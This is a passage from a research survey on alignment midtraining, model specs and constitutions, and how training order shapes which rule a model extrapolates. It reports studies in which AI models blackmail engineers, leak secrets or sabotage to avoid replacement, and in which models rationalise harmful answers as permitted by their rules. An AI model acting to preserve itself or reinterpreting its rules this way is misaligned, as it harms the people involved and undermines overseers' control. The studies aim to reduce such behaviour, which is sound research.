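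These statements were short, and they conflicted with the examples. Later researchers have used far more text, placed it before the examples, and chosen examples that are compatible with it.

### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

A *model spec*, or constitution, is a document that describes how a developer wants its model to behave. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model on documents about a spec changes what it learns from later examples. The method does this training in an added *midtraining* stage, between general pretraining and fine-tuning on conversations.

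In one experiment, researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one spec, the assistant preferred things that are affordable and easy to find, and in the other, it preferred things associated with America. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec preferred cheaper items in fields such as art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the America spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly.

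A calculation with made-up weights shows why both stages might be necessary. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 90 on having no such preferences, 8 on preferring certain cheeses and nothing more, 1 on preferring affordable things and 1 on preferring American things. The cheese conversations rule out the first possibility, which leaves affordability with 10% of the remaining weight. Suppose the documents then multiply the weight on affordability by 40. Its share would be 40 parts in 139, or 29%, without the cheese conversations and 40 parts in 49, or 82%, with them.

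Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six open models and looked for this kind of interaction. If $T$ is how often a model shows the value, they calculated

$$T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{examples}}-T_{\text{documents}}+T_{\text{neither}}.$$

The result is zero if the documents add the same amount of the value whatever training follows, and positive if they increase how much of it the model learns from the examples. In the made-up case, the result is 0.82 − 0.10 − 0.29 + 0.01 = 0.44.

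The largest interaction Baines and colleagues found was 0.20. Across two specs and six models, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The model with the strongest interaction for affordability had none for America, and the model with the strongest interaction for America had none for affordability. In three models, the America documents had more effect without the cheese conversations than with them. The reproduction used one run per condition, and the researchers had to recreate some data and scoring code that Li and colleagues had not released. Still, it suggests that the documents often teach a value directly, and that their effect on what the examples teach varies a lot between models.

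### Agents that are about to be replaced

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem called *agentic misalignment*. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent finds out from the messages that it may be replaced. It has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company secrets or endangering an employee.

Their spec for this problem discussed self-preservation. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations in which an assistant behaved as the spec describes. None of these conversations involved email, tools or a hidden temptation.

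The main baseline skipped the documents and used conversations that included written reasoning, following a method called deliberative alignment. The table gives the share of test runs in which the models misbehaved. Baines and colleagues reran the test on the models that Li and colleagues had released.

| Model | Training | Li and colleagues | Baines and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary instruction training | 68% | 67% |
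| Qwen2.5-32B | Conversations with reasoning | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 5% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary instruction training | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | Conversations with reasoning | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | Documents, then conversations with reasoning | 7% | 11% |

Baines and colleagues also retrained the Qwen2.5 models themselves and got similar rates, 44% without the documents and 6% with them. This result is therefore much firmer than the one about cheese, at least for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, conversations with reasoning had already removed most of the misbehaviour, and the documents reduced it by a further 3 to 7 percentage points. In both models, combining the documents with conversations that contained no written reasoning worked better than using conversations with reasoning but no documents.

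The advantage was largest when fine-tuning data were scarce. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to perform comparably. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations had no reasoning and about 10 times fewer when they included it. But at the largest dataset sizes, Qwen3 trained on conversations with reasoning almost never misbehaved, whether or not it had seen the documents. Enough examples may make the documents unnecessary, or the test may have become too easy to reveal a difference.

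### Do the reasons matter, or only the detail?

A spec that explains its rules is longer and more specific than one that only lists them. To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the added length and detail, Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third split each rule into many narrower ones until it was as long as the second. The researchers used equal amounts of documents and conversations for each spec.

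Explanations and extra, narrower rules both reduced misbehaviour. They differed more in how often a model reinterpreted its own rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) made a similar comparison in *It's Just a Small Weapon* and found little difference. Their three constitutions contained the same five rules. The first gave no reason for them, the second said they were binding because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of them from a duty to support America. For each constitution, they trained a separate copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on documents about it, then on answers that followed it, then by reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following it. The two versions that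 had been taught a reason gave it when asked about their choices, but all three did about equally well on tests of misalignment and honesty.

The two studies gave quite different kinds of reasons. Li and colleagues explained what each rule was for, while the American constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that the country's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason could not help a model much in deciding whether an action in a new case counts as harm. Khursheed and colleagues also trained their models much more heavily on following the rules, which may have left less for the reasons to add.

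They then rewarded the models for breaking a rule by answering harmful requests that were rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through this training, the models trained on constitutions gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b. By the end, the rates were about the same. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm learned just as slowly, so the rule had not caused the delay. In 92% of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so in 34% of its harmful answers. Teaching the rules apparently affected how the models justified the behaviour more than whether they learned it.

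### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has used related methods on its own models. Claude Opus 4 and other models of its generation sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down in a fictional test scenario. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how they tried to correct this, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios that tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

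The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios much like the test. They used about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not give in to the temptation, but the rate at which it gave in on the test only fell from 22% to 15%. They then generated new responses with a system prompt that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed the prompt before training. The assistant still acted correctly in these responses, but it now discussed its values and obligations instead of simply ignoring the temptation. Training on responses from the best of several such prompts reduced the rate to about 3%.

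One would expect this if the transcripts fit more than one rule. Declining to sabotage a rival system fits a rule about honesty, but it also fits a habit of finishing the assigned task and leaving everything else alone. Written reasons help show which rule is meant, as explanations did for the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained to choose objects. However, the reasons here were part of the training answers, so the experiment shows the value of better examples rather than of teaching reasons separately.

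A third dataset looked much less like the test. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight for a good purpose, and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice lowered the rate to about 1%, matching the result from about 85 million tokens of the tempting scenarios. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment, whereas training on scenarios like the test had improved the test score without making the model much better elsewhere.

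Kutasov and colleagues then generated documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with stories in which AI characters behaved well. In one experiment, training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. The rate was still falling at around 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tried. When they rewrote the same content as questions and answers, models remembered it less accurately. They suggest that a model learns facts about the world mainly from documents, while a chat in which the assistant states something new might teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

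To see whether the effect would last, Kutasov and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

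### Where the effect faded

Two months earlier, OpenAI had published a mostly negative result using documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). That paper reported on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. When about 1% of the training text described AI systems making good choices in high-stakes situations, the share of bad choices on a multiple-choice test fell from 45% to 9%. On questions from a textbook, for which the researchers had generated no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. A difference remained after ordinary training for conversation and safety.

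OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents. A second copy trained on matching documents in which the AI systems chose badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training in subjects such as maths and coding, with no safety training.

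On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. On most conversation tests, the copy trained on text about good AI systems behaved about the same as the copy trained on text about bad ones, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests with tools and longer tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly.

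Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had more success with Gemini 3 Flash in mid-2026, but only after many weeks without a positive result. They trained it on documents about a version of Gemini with certain good traits, on chat examples showing those traits, or on both. They chose four safety tests that differed from the training data. In one, the model acted as a therapist while another model played a client with worsening delusions. In another, an auditing model adapted its strategy over five turns to try to make the model violate the traits. Chat examples improved the results on all four tests, and the documents improved them on most, often adding to the effect of the examples.

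The team's early documents often damaged the model's general abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of one already trained to chat seemed to help. So did planning each document around a trait, a way of showing it and a reason for it, and replacing a short list of traits with a fuller account of when to set each one aside. The team did not test these changes separately. It suspects that a model learns to show a trait all the time if too many documents present a situation that calls for the trait and then show it.

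### What might explain the disagreement

| Study | What the documents described | What came next | Result on tests unlike the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons behind it | Conversations that followed the spec | Much less misbehaviour |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, with stories about good AI | General conversations, then training to be harmless | Less misbehaviour |
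| OpenAI | Fictional AI systems making good choices | Reasoning training without safety training | No consistent effect |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's traits and the reasons for them | Conversations that showed the traits | Better on most tests |

The content of the documents may explain some of the differences, but their volume does not, since OpenAI used eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues. OpenAI's documents showed AI characters choosing well and explained why they rejected the alternative, but did not describe a single set of principles or say that the principles were those of the model being trained. Kutasov and colleagues did get a reduction from 14 million tokens of fiction alone, so fiction can help, but their stories were based on a constitution, while OpenAI's were based on scenarios written for a multiple-choice test.

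Differences in later training are a more likely explanation. Li and colleagues and Google DeepMind followed the documents with examples of the intended behaviour, which the model could interpret using the documents. OpenAI provided no such examples, and its reasoning training rewarded correct answers regardless of the model's values. The effect lasted when later training rewarded good behaviour, faded when it rewarded neither good nor bad behaviour, and broke down when Khursheed and colleagues rewarded bad behaviour. These studies differ in so many other ways that the pattern is only suggestive.

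The choice of tests also matters. OpenAI's conversation tests included a blackmail scenario based on the same earlier research as the tests used by Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues. In that scenario, the OpenAI test most similar to theirs, the copy that had seen good AI systems behaved better than the other two, which agrees with their positive results. OpenAI's negative conclusion came from a much wider range of tests.

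Baines and colleagues varied some of these factors within a single setting. A model assigned trading voyages to competing crews, either by following a charter of fairness rules or by minimizing cost. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments. Both principles gave the same answer on these assignments, so the examples didn't show which one to follow. When the principles later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained instead on documents about cost chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time.

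The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones in which the cheaper crew was right and the charter's choice was wrong. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Baines and colleagues call this brittle, but the data were no longer ambiguous, because minimizing cost fitted every example and the charter failed on 164. If the learner assigns a 1% probability to a follower of the charter breaking it on any given assignment, each conflicting example supplies about 6.6 bits of evidence against the charter. Together the 164 examples supply more than 1,000 bits, so a model that kept to the charter would have been ignoring very strong evidence. The result is still a practical warning, because real training data contain mistakes and a developer may not know which 2% are wrong.

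For agentic misalignment, the documents gave some protection against contrary examples. When 2% of the conversations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5 misbehaved 31% of the time with the documents and 65% without them. When 20% did, the model with the documents misbehaved 67% of the time, the same rate as before any of this training.

Two other results are harder to attribute to conflicting evidence. The charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the assignments demonstrated only five. Documents about all seven raised compliance with the two undemonstrated clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, so much of what the documents taught may have come from their examples.

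The training method also mattered. Baines and colleagues trained Gemma 4 on the ambiguous assignments either by imitation or by reinforcement learning without written reasoning, neither of which gave the model any reason to prefer cost. Documents about the charter increased charter-following by 34 percentage points after imitation, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning.

### What does reciting a principle show?

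The simplest check on such training is to ask the model about the documents. Google DeepMind's team asked questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well the answers matched the team's list of traits. Midtraining raised these scores much more than chat examples did. But the early models that recited the traits did not reliably show them in conversation.

Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection. Across models trained on different mixtures of documents, those that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. But these models had also trained on different amounts of text, so more documents could have improved both without recall affecting behaviour. In the charter experiment, the model trained on the 2% of contrary examples did not follow the charter, but it still knew the clauses and said it preferred following rules to making a profit about as often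 as the model that did follow them. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, a charter-trained model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew.

Recall therefore verifies that the message reached the model, but not that the model uses it to choose between rules. Slocum and colleagues designed stricter tests for false facts implanted in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers bake cakes at 450°F when the usual temperature is 350°F:

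- *Generality*: does the model use the fact in related tasks, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs?
- *Robustness*: does it keep to the fact when told that some of its training was false, or when another model argues against it for four turns?
- *Internal representation*: does a linear classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones place the fact among the true ones?

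Beliefs from a persuasive system prompt generalized well. The model wrote code and made estimates as if the false fact were true, but it often abandoned the fact when challenged. Beliefs from synthetic documents usually survived such challenges. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to make prompted beliefs as robust by training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt listed. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still abandoned the beliefs in longer arguments.

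Implausible claims were harder to implant. After training on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the claim as false when asked to criticize a text containing it. In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These caught most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones. This does not prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods they caught, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than normal text, and the classifiers may have picked up on that.

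The researchers tested only facts about the world, not values. A model can accept a fact without its preferences changing. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and needless medical diagnoses changed the model's attitude when it answered direct questions, but not what it did in related tasks. Training on conversations that expressed political opinions did carry over to a task, which agrees with Google DeepMind's experience that chat examples were more dependable.

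Documents about a model's own character make factual claims, such as "Claude does not blackmail people", and a model could believe such a claim about Claude without behaving accordingly. Kutasov and colleagues saw a sign of this when their models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

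### Documents as descriptions of a character

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* offers an explanation of why documents about an AI's character might affect its behaviour. To predict text well, a pretrained model has to simulate the people and characters in it. A chat assistant is one such character, and later training refines it without fundamentally changing it. Examples of the assistant's behaviour are therefore also evidence about its personality. Cheating on a programming task suggests a subversive or malicious personality, unless the user asked for the cheating. The paper uses this exception to explain inoculation prompting.

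On this view, documents and stories change which characters are likely before the examples select one. That would explain why stories with no blackmail in them reduced blackmail. The view also fits an experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, who renamed the AI in one of their scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI was called Claude than when it had another name, as if its safety training were tied partly to that character rather than to the model as a whole.

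The same idea suggests that documents could confine bad behaviour to a special role. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. Their method reduced misalignment in one model, but no more than inoculation prompting did, and it did not work reliably at two other model sizes.

Some evidence doesn't fit this account well. If a model adopts the characters in its training documents, documents about badly behaved AI systems should make it behave worse. In OpenAI's experiment, a model trained on such documents behaved at least as well in conversation as one trained on no documents. Tice and colleagues found that documents about bad AI systems initially made their models somewhat worse on the questions that had inspired those documents. After further training for conversation and safety, the same models did better than ones that had never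 seen the documents. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about misalignment of either kind might make misalignment easier for a model to recognize, so that later training can correct it more efficiently.

Anthropic is unsure how complete the account is, and whether it will still hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive. Models might then become less like characters drawn from text, and documents about a character would affect them less. The weak effects after OpenAI's reasoning training are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that a large amount of later training weakens the effects of earlier training.

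## Does the order of training change how a model extrapolates?

Early training can change what a model learns from later examples. If many sets of parameter values fit the data, the starting point and early steps of gradient descent influence which set the model ends up with.

The earlier model scores objects by $w_s s+w_c c$, where squares and red are positive and circles and blue are negative. Larger numbers now mean a more distinct feature, and the model predicts a reward when the score is positive. All the training objects earn a reward. Some are crisp squares in pale red, with $(s, c) = (2, 1)$, and the others are blurred squares in vivid red, with $(s, c) = (1, 2)$. Both weights start at zero. Training adds a multiple of an object's features to the weights until that object's score reaches 1, then moves to the next object.

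| Order | Weights after the first kind | Final weights | Score of a blue square, (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp shapes first | (0.40, 0.20) | (0.44, 0.28) | 0.32 |
| Vivid colours first | (0.20, 0.40) | (0.28, 0.44) | −0.32 |

Both final models fit all the training objects, but only one of them predicts a reward for the blue square. After training on crisp shapes, the model already gives the vivid objects a score of 0.8, so training on them next teaches it little about colour. If the target were instead a score of exactly 1 for every object, only the weights (⅓, ⅓) would fit, and repeated small steps would reach them in either training order.

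A similar effect occurs in networks trained on shuffled data, because they learn some features faster than others. In *gradient starvation*, a feature learned early removes most of the error, which leaves little signal for learning other features. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), researchers brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, and the trained network told them apart by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network that used both coordinates of points in a plane, but ignored one when a slight shift in the data made the other sufficient. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a two-layer network whose task is to tell whether two bits differ. A simpler feature that correlates with the answer competes with the true feature, and always comes to dominate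 when the correlation is as strong as possible.

The order of the examples themselves matters because each step changes the gradient at the next. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients for two batches of examples, $H_A$ and $H_B$ the matrices describing how those gradients change as the parameters move, and $\eta$ the step size. Training on A and then B, rather than B and then A, changes the parameters by approximately

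$$\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B).$$

LeDoux (2026) argues in *The Order Is The Message* that these small effects mostly cancel under random shuffling, so their sum over $n$ steps grows only like $\sqrt n$. A consistent order can align the effects so that their sum grows like $n$, a hundredfold difference over 10,000 steps.

### Curriculum learning

The best-known way to choose an order is *curriculum learning*, which presents easy examples before hard ones. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, define it through a series of training distributions

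$$Q_\lambda(z)\propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z),$$

where $P$ is the final training distribution, $z$ is an example and $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1. The weight $W_\lambda(z)$ lies between 0 and 1, never falls as $\lambda$ rises, and ends at 1 for every example. The variety of examples, measured by the entropy of $Q_\lambda$, must also increase. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the early stages act as a smoothed version of the problem and guide training towards a better solution.

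"Curriculum Learning" (Bengio et al., 2009) tested whether training on easy examples first helps a network classify small grey images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. The network trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. Across 20 random seeds, it made the fewest errors on the full range when it trained on the easy shapes for half of the 256 available passes. The curriculum also gave the network more examples in total, so the researchers trained another network on both sets pooled, which still did significantly worse than the best curriculum.

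Later evidence was less favourable. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. On two standard collections of small photographs, they tried 180 schedules for enlarging the training set, adding images from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, or at random. No schedule or order significantly beat ordinary training after they accounted for how many schedules they had tried.

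Easiest-first training did help when the model trained for 1,760 or 352 steps instead of 17,600, and when 20 to 80% of the labels were scrambled. But at 20% and 60%, the best schedules in effect never used the mislabelled images, so the benefit there came largely from leaving data out.

Changing the order of training may help a model learn faster without changing the rule it learns. *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs* (2023) proves that a network trained with a noisy form of gradient descent can learn parity in fewer steps if it sees sparse inputs first. That result concerns training speed, and Bengio and colleagues and Wu and colleagues measured accuracy on new examples of the kind used in training, so none of these results show whether order changes extrapolation.

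### The same data in a different order

LeDoux trained a network on arithmetic modulo 9,973, keeping the examples fixed and varying only their order. The training set contained 0.3% of the possible problems. When the examples were reshuffled on every pass, the network solved 0.30% of test problems after 5,000 passes. Two orders that stayed the same on every pass led to 99.5% accuracy, one after 487 passes and the other after 659. One of these orders was designed for the task, and the other was a random order that LeDoux kept reusing. A third fixed order prevented learning altogether.

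The test problems were of the same kind as the training problems, so this did not test out-of-distribution behaviour. The shuffled network might also have caught up eventually, because networks sometimes generalize on such tasks long after memorizing the training set. LeDoux argues that 0.3% of the problems is too few for this late generalization under random shuffling.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, training 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had properly nested brackets or had unequal numbers of opening and closing ones, so a model could classify them correctly by checking the nesting or by only comparing the two counts. The test strings had equal counts but bad nesting, such as `())(`. Each model was trained on the same 200,000 strings five times, in one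 of three shuffled orders and from one of five sets of starting weights.

All the models were at least 99% accurate on new strings of the kind they were trained on. Changing only the shuffle of the training data often moved accuracy on the badly nested strings by 10 percentage points or more, and changing only the starting weights had about as much influence. The largest differences from either factor exceeded 90 points. Order alone can change how a model extrapolates, but the shuffles were random, so the experiment doesn't show which order would produce the nesting rule. None of the single-layer models learned to check nesting, so changing the order did not overcome every limit of the architecture.

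Some of the single-layer models seemed to retain a rule from earlier in training. Of the 30 trained without weight decay, 18 judged the badly nested strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening bracket. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it fails on half of the negative examples there. Other single-layer models appeared to adopt the same rule during training and then drop it. The researchers suspect that the 18 models had learned to suppress an early shortcut on familiar strings without removing it.

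### Training the last layer first

A developer can also keep the data fixed and choose which parameters to train first. To adapt a pretrained network to a new task, developers usually add a new last layer, called the head, and fine-tune all the parameters at once. *Linear probing* trains only the head and leaves the pretrained features unchanged. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares these two methods with linear probing followed by full fine-tuning.

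A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose pretraining has produced the feature $x_1+x_2$, and the correct output is twice that. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always zero. Linear probing can only multiply the feature by a number, and fitting the data requires that number to be 2, so the model is also correct when $x_2$ is not zero.

If the head starts at zero, full fine-tuning changes the head and the feature together. The feature's weight on $x_1$ grows, but its weight on $x_2$ gets no gradient and stays at 1. With very small steps, training ends with a head of about 1.25 and a feature of about $1.60x_1+x_2$. The model then computes about $2x_1+1.25x_2$, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero. If the developer trains the head first, the head reaches 2 and the error is zero, so full fine-tuning afterward changes nothing.

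Kumar and colleagues studied linear networks with perfect pretrained features, under mild conditions on the training data. They proved that full fine-tuning from a random head has some OOD error at every point in training, so stopping early cannot remove it, while probing first leaves none. They did not prove this for imperfect features, where some fine-tuning is useful because the head alone may be unable to fit the data.

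Their experiments used pretrained image models and ten out-of-distribution test sets. In one, models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings.

| Method | Average accuracy on familiar data | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the ten OOD sets, both of which closely imitated the training data. Even when the researchers used OOD accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%. On one dataset where they measured how far the networks' features moved, full fine-tuning moved them more for images from the training distribution than for OOD ones, as the theory predicts. Linear probing before fine-tuning reduced the movement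 to less than a tenth of what full fine-tuning alone produced.

This is strong evidence that choosing the order of training can improve extrapolation without changing the data. But the method preserves whatever pretraining has taught, whether or not the intended rule needs it. If the pretrained features represent colour clearly and shape poorly, a head trained first on red squares and blue circles will probably rely on colour. Full fine-tuning will then have little error left to correct, so it will teach the model little about shape.

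### Choosing levels by regret

In the video game CoinRun, an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. Di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far end. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent could still play well, but it was pursuing the wrong goal, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent this failure.

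If such levels are rarer, ordinary training may not correct the mistake. Suppose the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, and an agent scores 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. An agent that always runs to the end, and misses the coin in those levels, averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this agent.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by *regret*, the amount by which the agent falls short of the best possible policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If policy $\pi$ has expected score $V(\pi;k)$ in level $k$, its regret there is

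$$G(\pi;k)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';k)-V(\pi;k).$$

*Minimax-regret* training tries to minimize a policy's largest regret over all levels. The agent that runs to the end has a regret of 1 in the levels where it misses the coin, however rare they are. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work as well, because some of them may be impossible for any agent and therefore have zero regret.

The guarantee has a short proof. If the agent can see which level it is in, one policy can in principle play every level optimally, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of zero has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on any mixture of those levels, including the mixture that occurs in use.

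The developer does not need to know what wrong goal the agent might adopt, but the levels that reveal that goal must be available for training, with correct rewards. The method must also find the levels with the highest regret, and training must get close to the minimax solution. If the search falls short, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds where a mouse looks for cheese or collects keys to open chests. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. When training levels were sampled at random, the mouse learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese, unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when the share was 1%. The most advanced one stored high-regret levels, edited them to make similar ones, and used a separate program to calculate the best possible score. It was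 robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

A developer usually cannot calculate the best possible score, so the other versions estimated it from the highest score seen so far in each level. In the world with keys and chests, the agent rarely achieved a high score by chance in the revealing levels, so the estimates were misleading and the same level-editing method did worse than random sampling. When the training levels included no revealing levels, the method could prevent misgeneralization only if its edits could create some.

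Choosing levels in this way changes the data as well as the order. The regret-based methods usually worked by giving the agent many more levels in which the two goals conflict. In the squares and circles example, this means searching for blue squares and training on them repeatedly. The methods' success is therefore weak evidence about the effect of order, and it depends on having correct rewards for the levels that distinguish the two goals.

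### When to introduce safety material

Experiments on the timing of safety material in pretraining have a similar difficulty. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The models started on text without harmful content. After 0, 20 or 60% of the tokens, the researchers added harmful material rewritten to explain the danger, along with conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. Some versions also included a tag that marks harmful text. A fourth model never received any of this material.

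With ordinary text generation, the models that started receiving the material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, both before and after instruction training. The model that never received it was the least safe before instruction training. After harmless fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at about 20% gave the best result.

A different way of generating text, which drops possible continuations when the model predicts that the harm tag will come next, worked best in these tests when the material was present from the beginning of training. Models trained on the tags earlier also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in their representations. But when the researchers optimized strings of characters to break through this protection, models were more resistant if the material had been introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training.

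A model that starts seeing safety material earlier also sees more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety material did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. But a moderate quantity might be best, whenever the model sees it. Separating the effects of timing and quantity would require giving each model the same amount at different times.

Tice and colleagues also varied when they trained their models on documents about AI systems making good choices. After further training for conversation and safety, a model trained on these documents throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on them only in a final stage that made up about 1% of pretraining. The second model was trained on only about a tenth as many tokens of these documents, so they seem to have more effect per token when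 added late. But the researchers did not repeat the runs with other random seeds, so the small difference may be due to chance. The experiments that used documents before demonstrations mostly compared including the documents with leaving them out, so they provide little evidence about order either.

### Why an order is hard to check

A developer can compare the instruction "shape decides the reward" with the model's choices. "Show crisp shapes before vivid colours" specifies only the training order. Training records can confirm that the order was followed, but the resulting model could still choose by colour. In the bracket experiment, models trained on the same strings in the same order could extrapolate differently because they had started from different weights.

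Inspecting the data does not reveal the effect of training order, because every order contains the same examples. LeDoux warns that someone could therefore use the order to influence a model without adding any suspicious examples. The finished model does not clearly show its training history either, because the last stage of training can hide what the model learned earlier, as happened when harmless fine-tuning followed training on insecure code. According to *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), there is no agreed test for separating the effects of the path through parameter space from those of data sampling and of the optimizer's memory of earlier steps. Published reports often omit details needed to tell these effects apart, such as the exact policy for ordering the data.

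The most direct check is to train again on the same data in another order, with several random seeds for each order, and compare the models on out-of-distribution inputs. This is easy for a small bracket classifier but takes much more compute for language models. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, even though their models were fairly small.

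## How can one check which rule a model has learned?

Comparing models trained with different random seeds can show that accuracy on familiar data does not reveal which rule a model has learned. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. On new sentences like those in training, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

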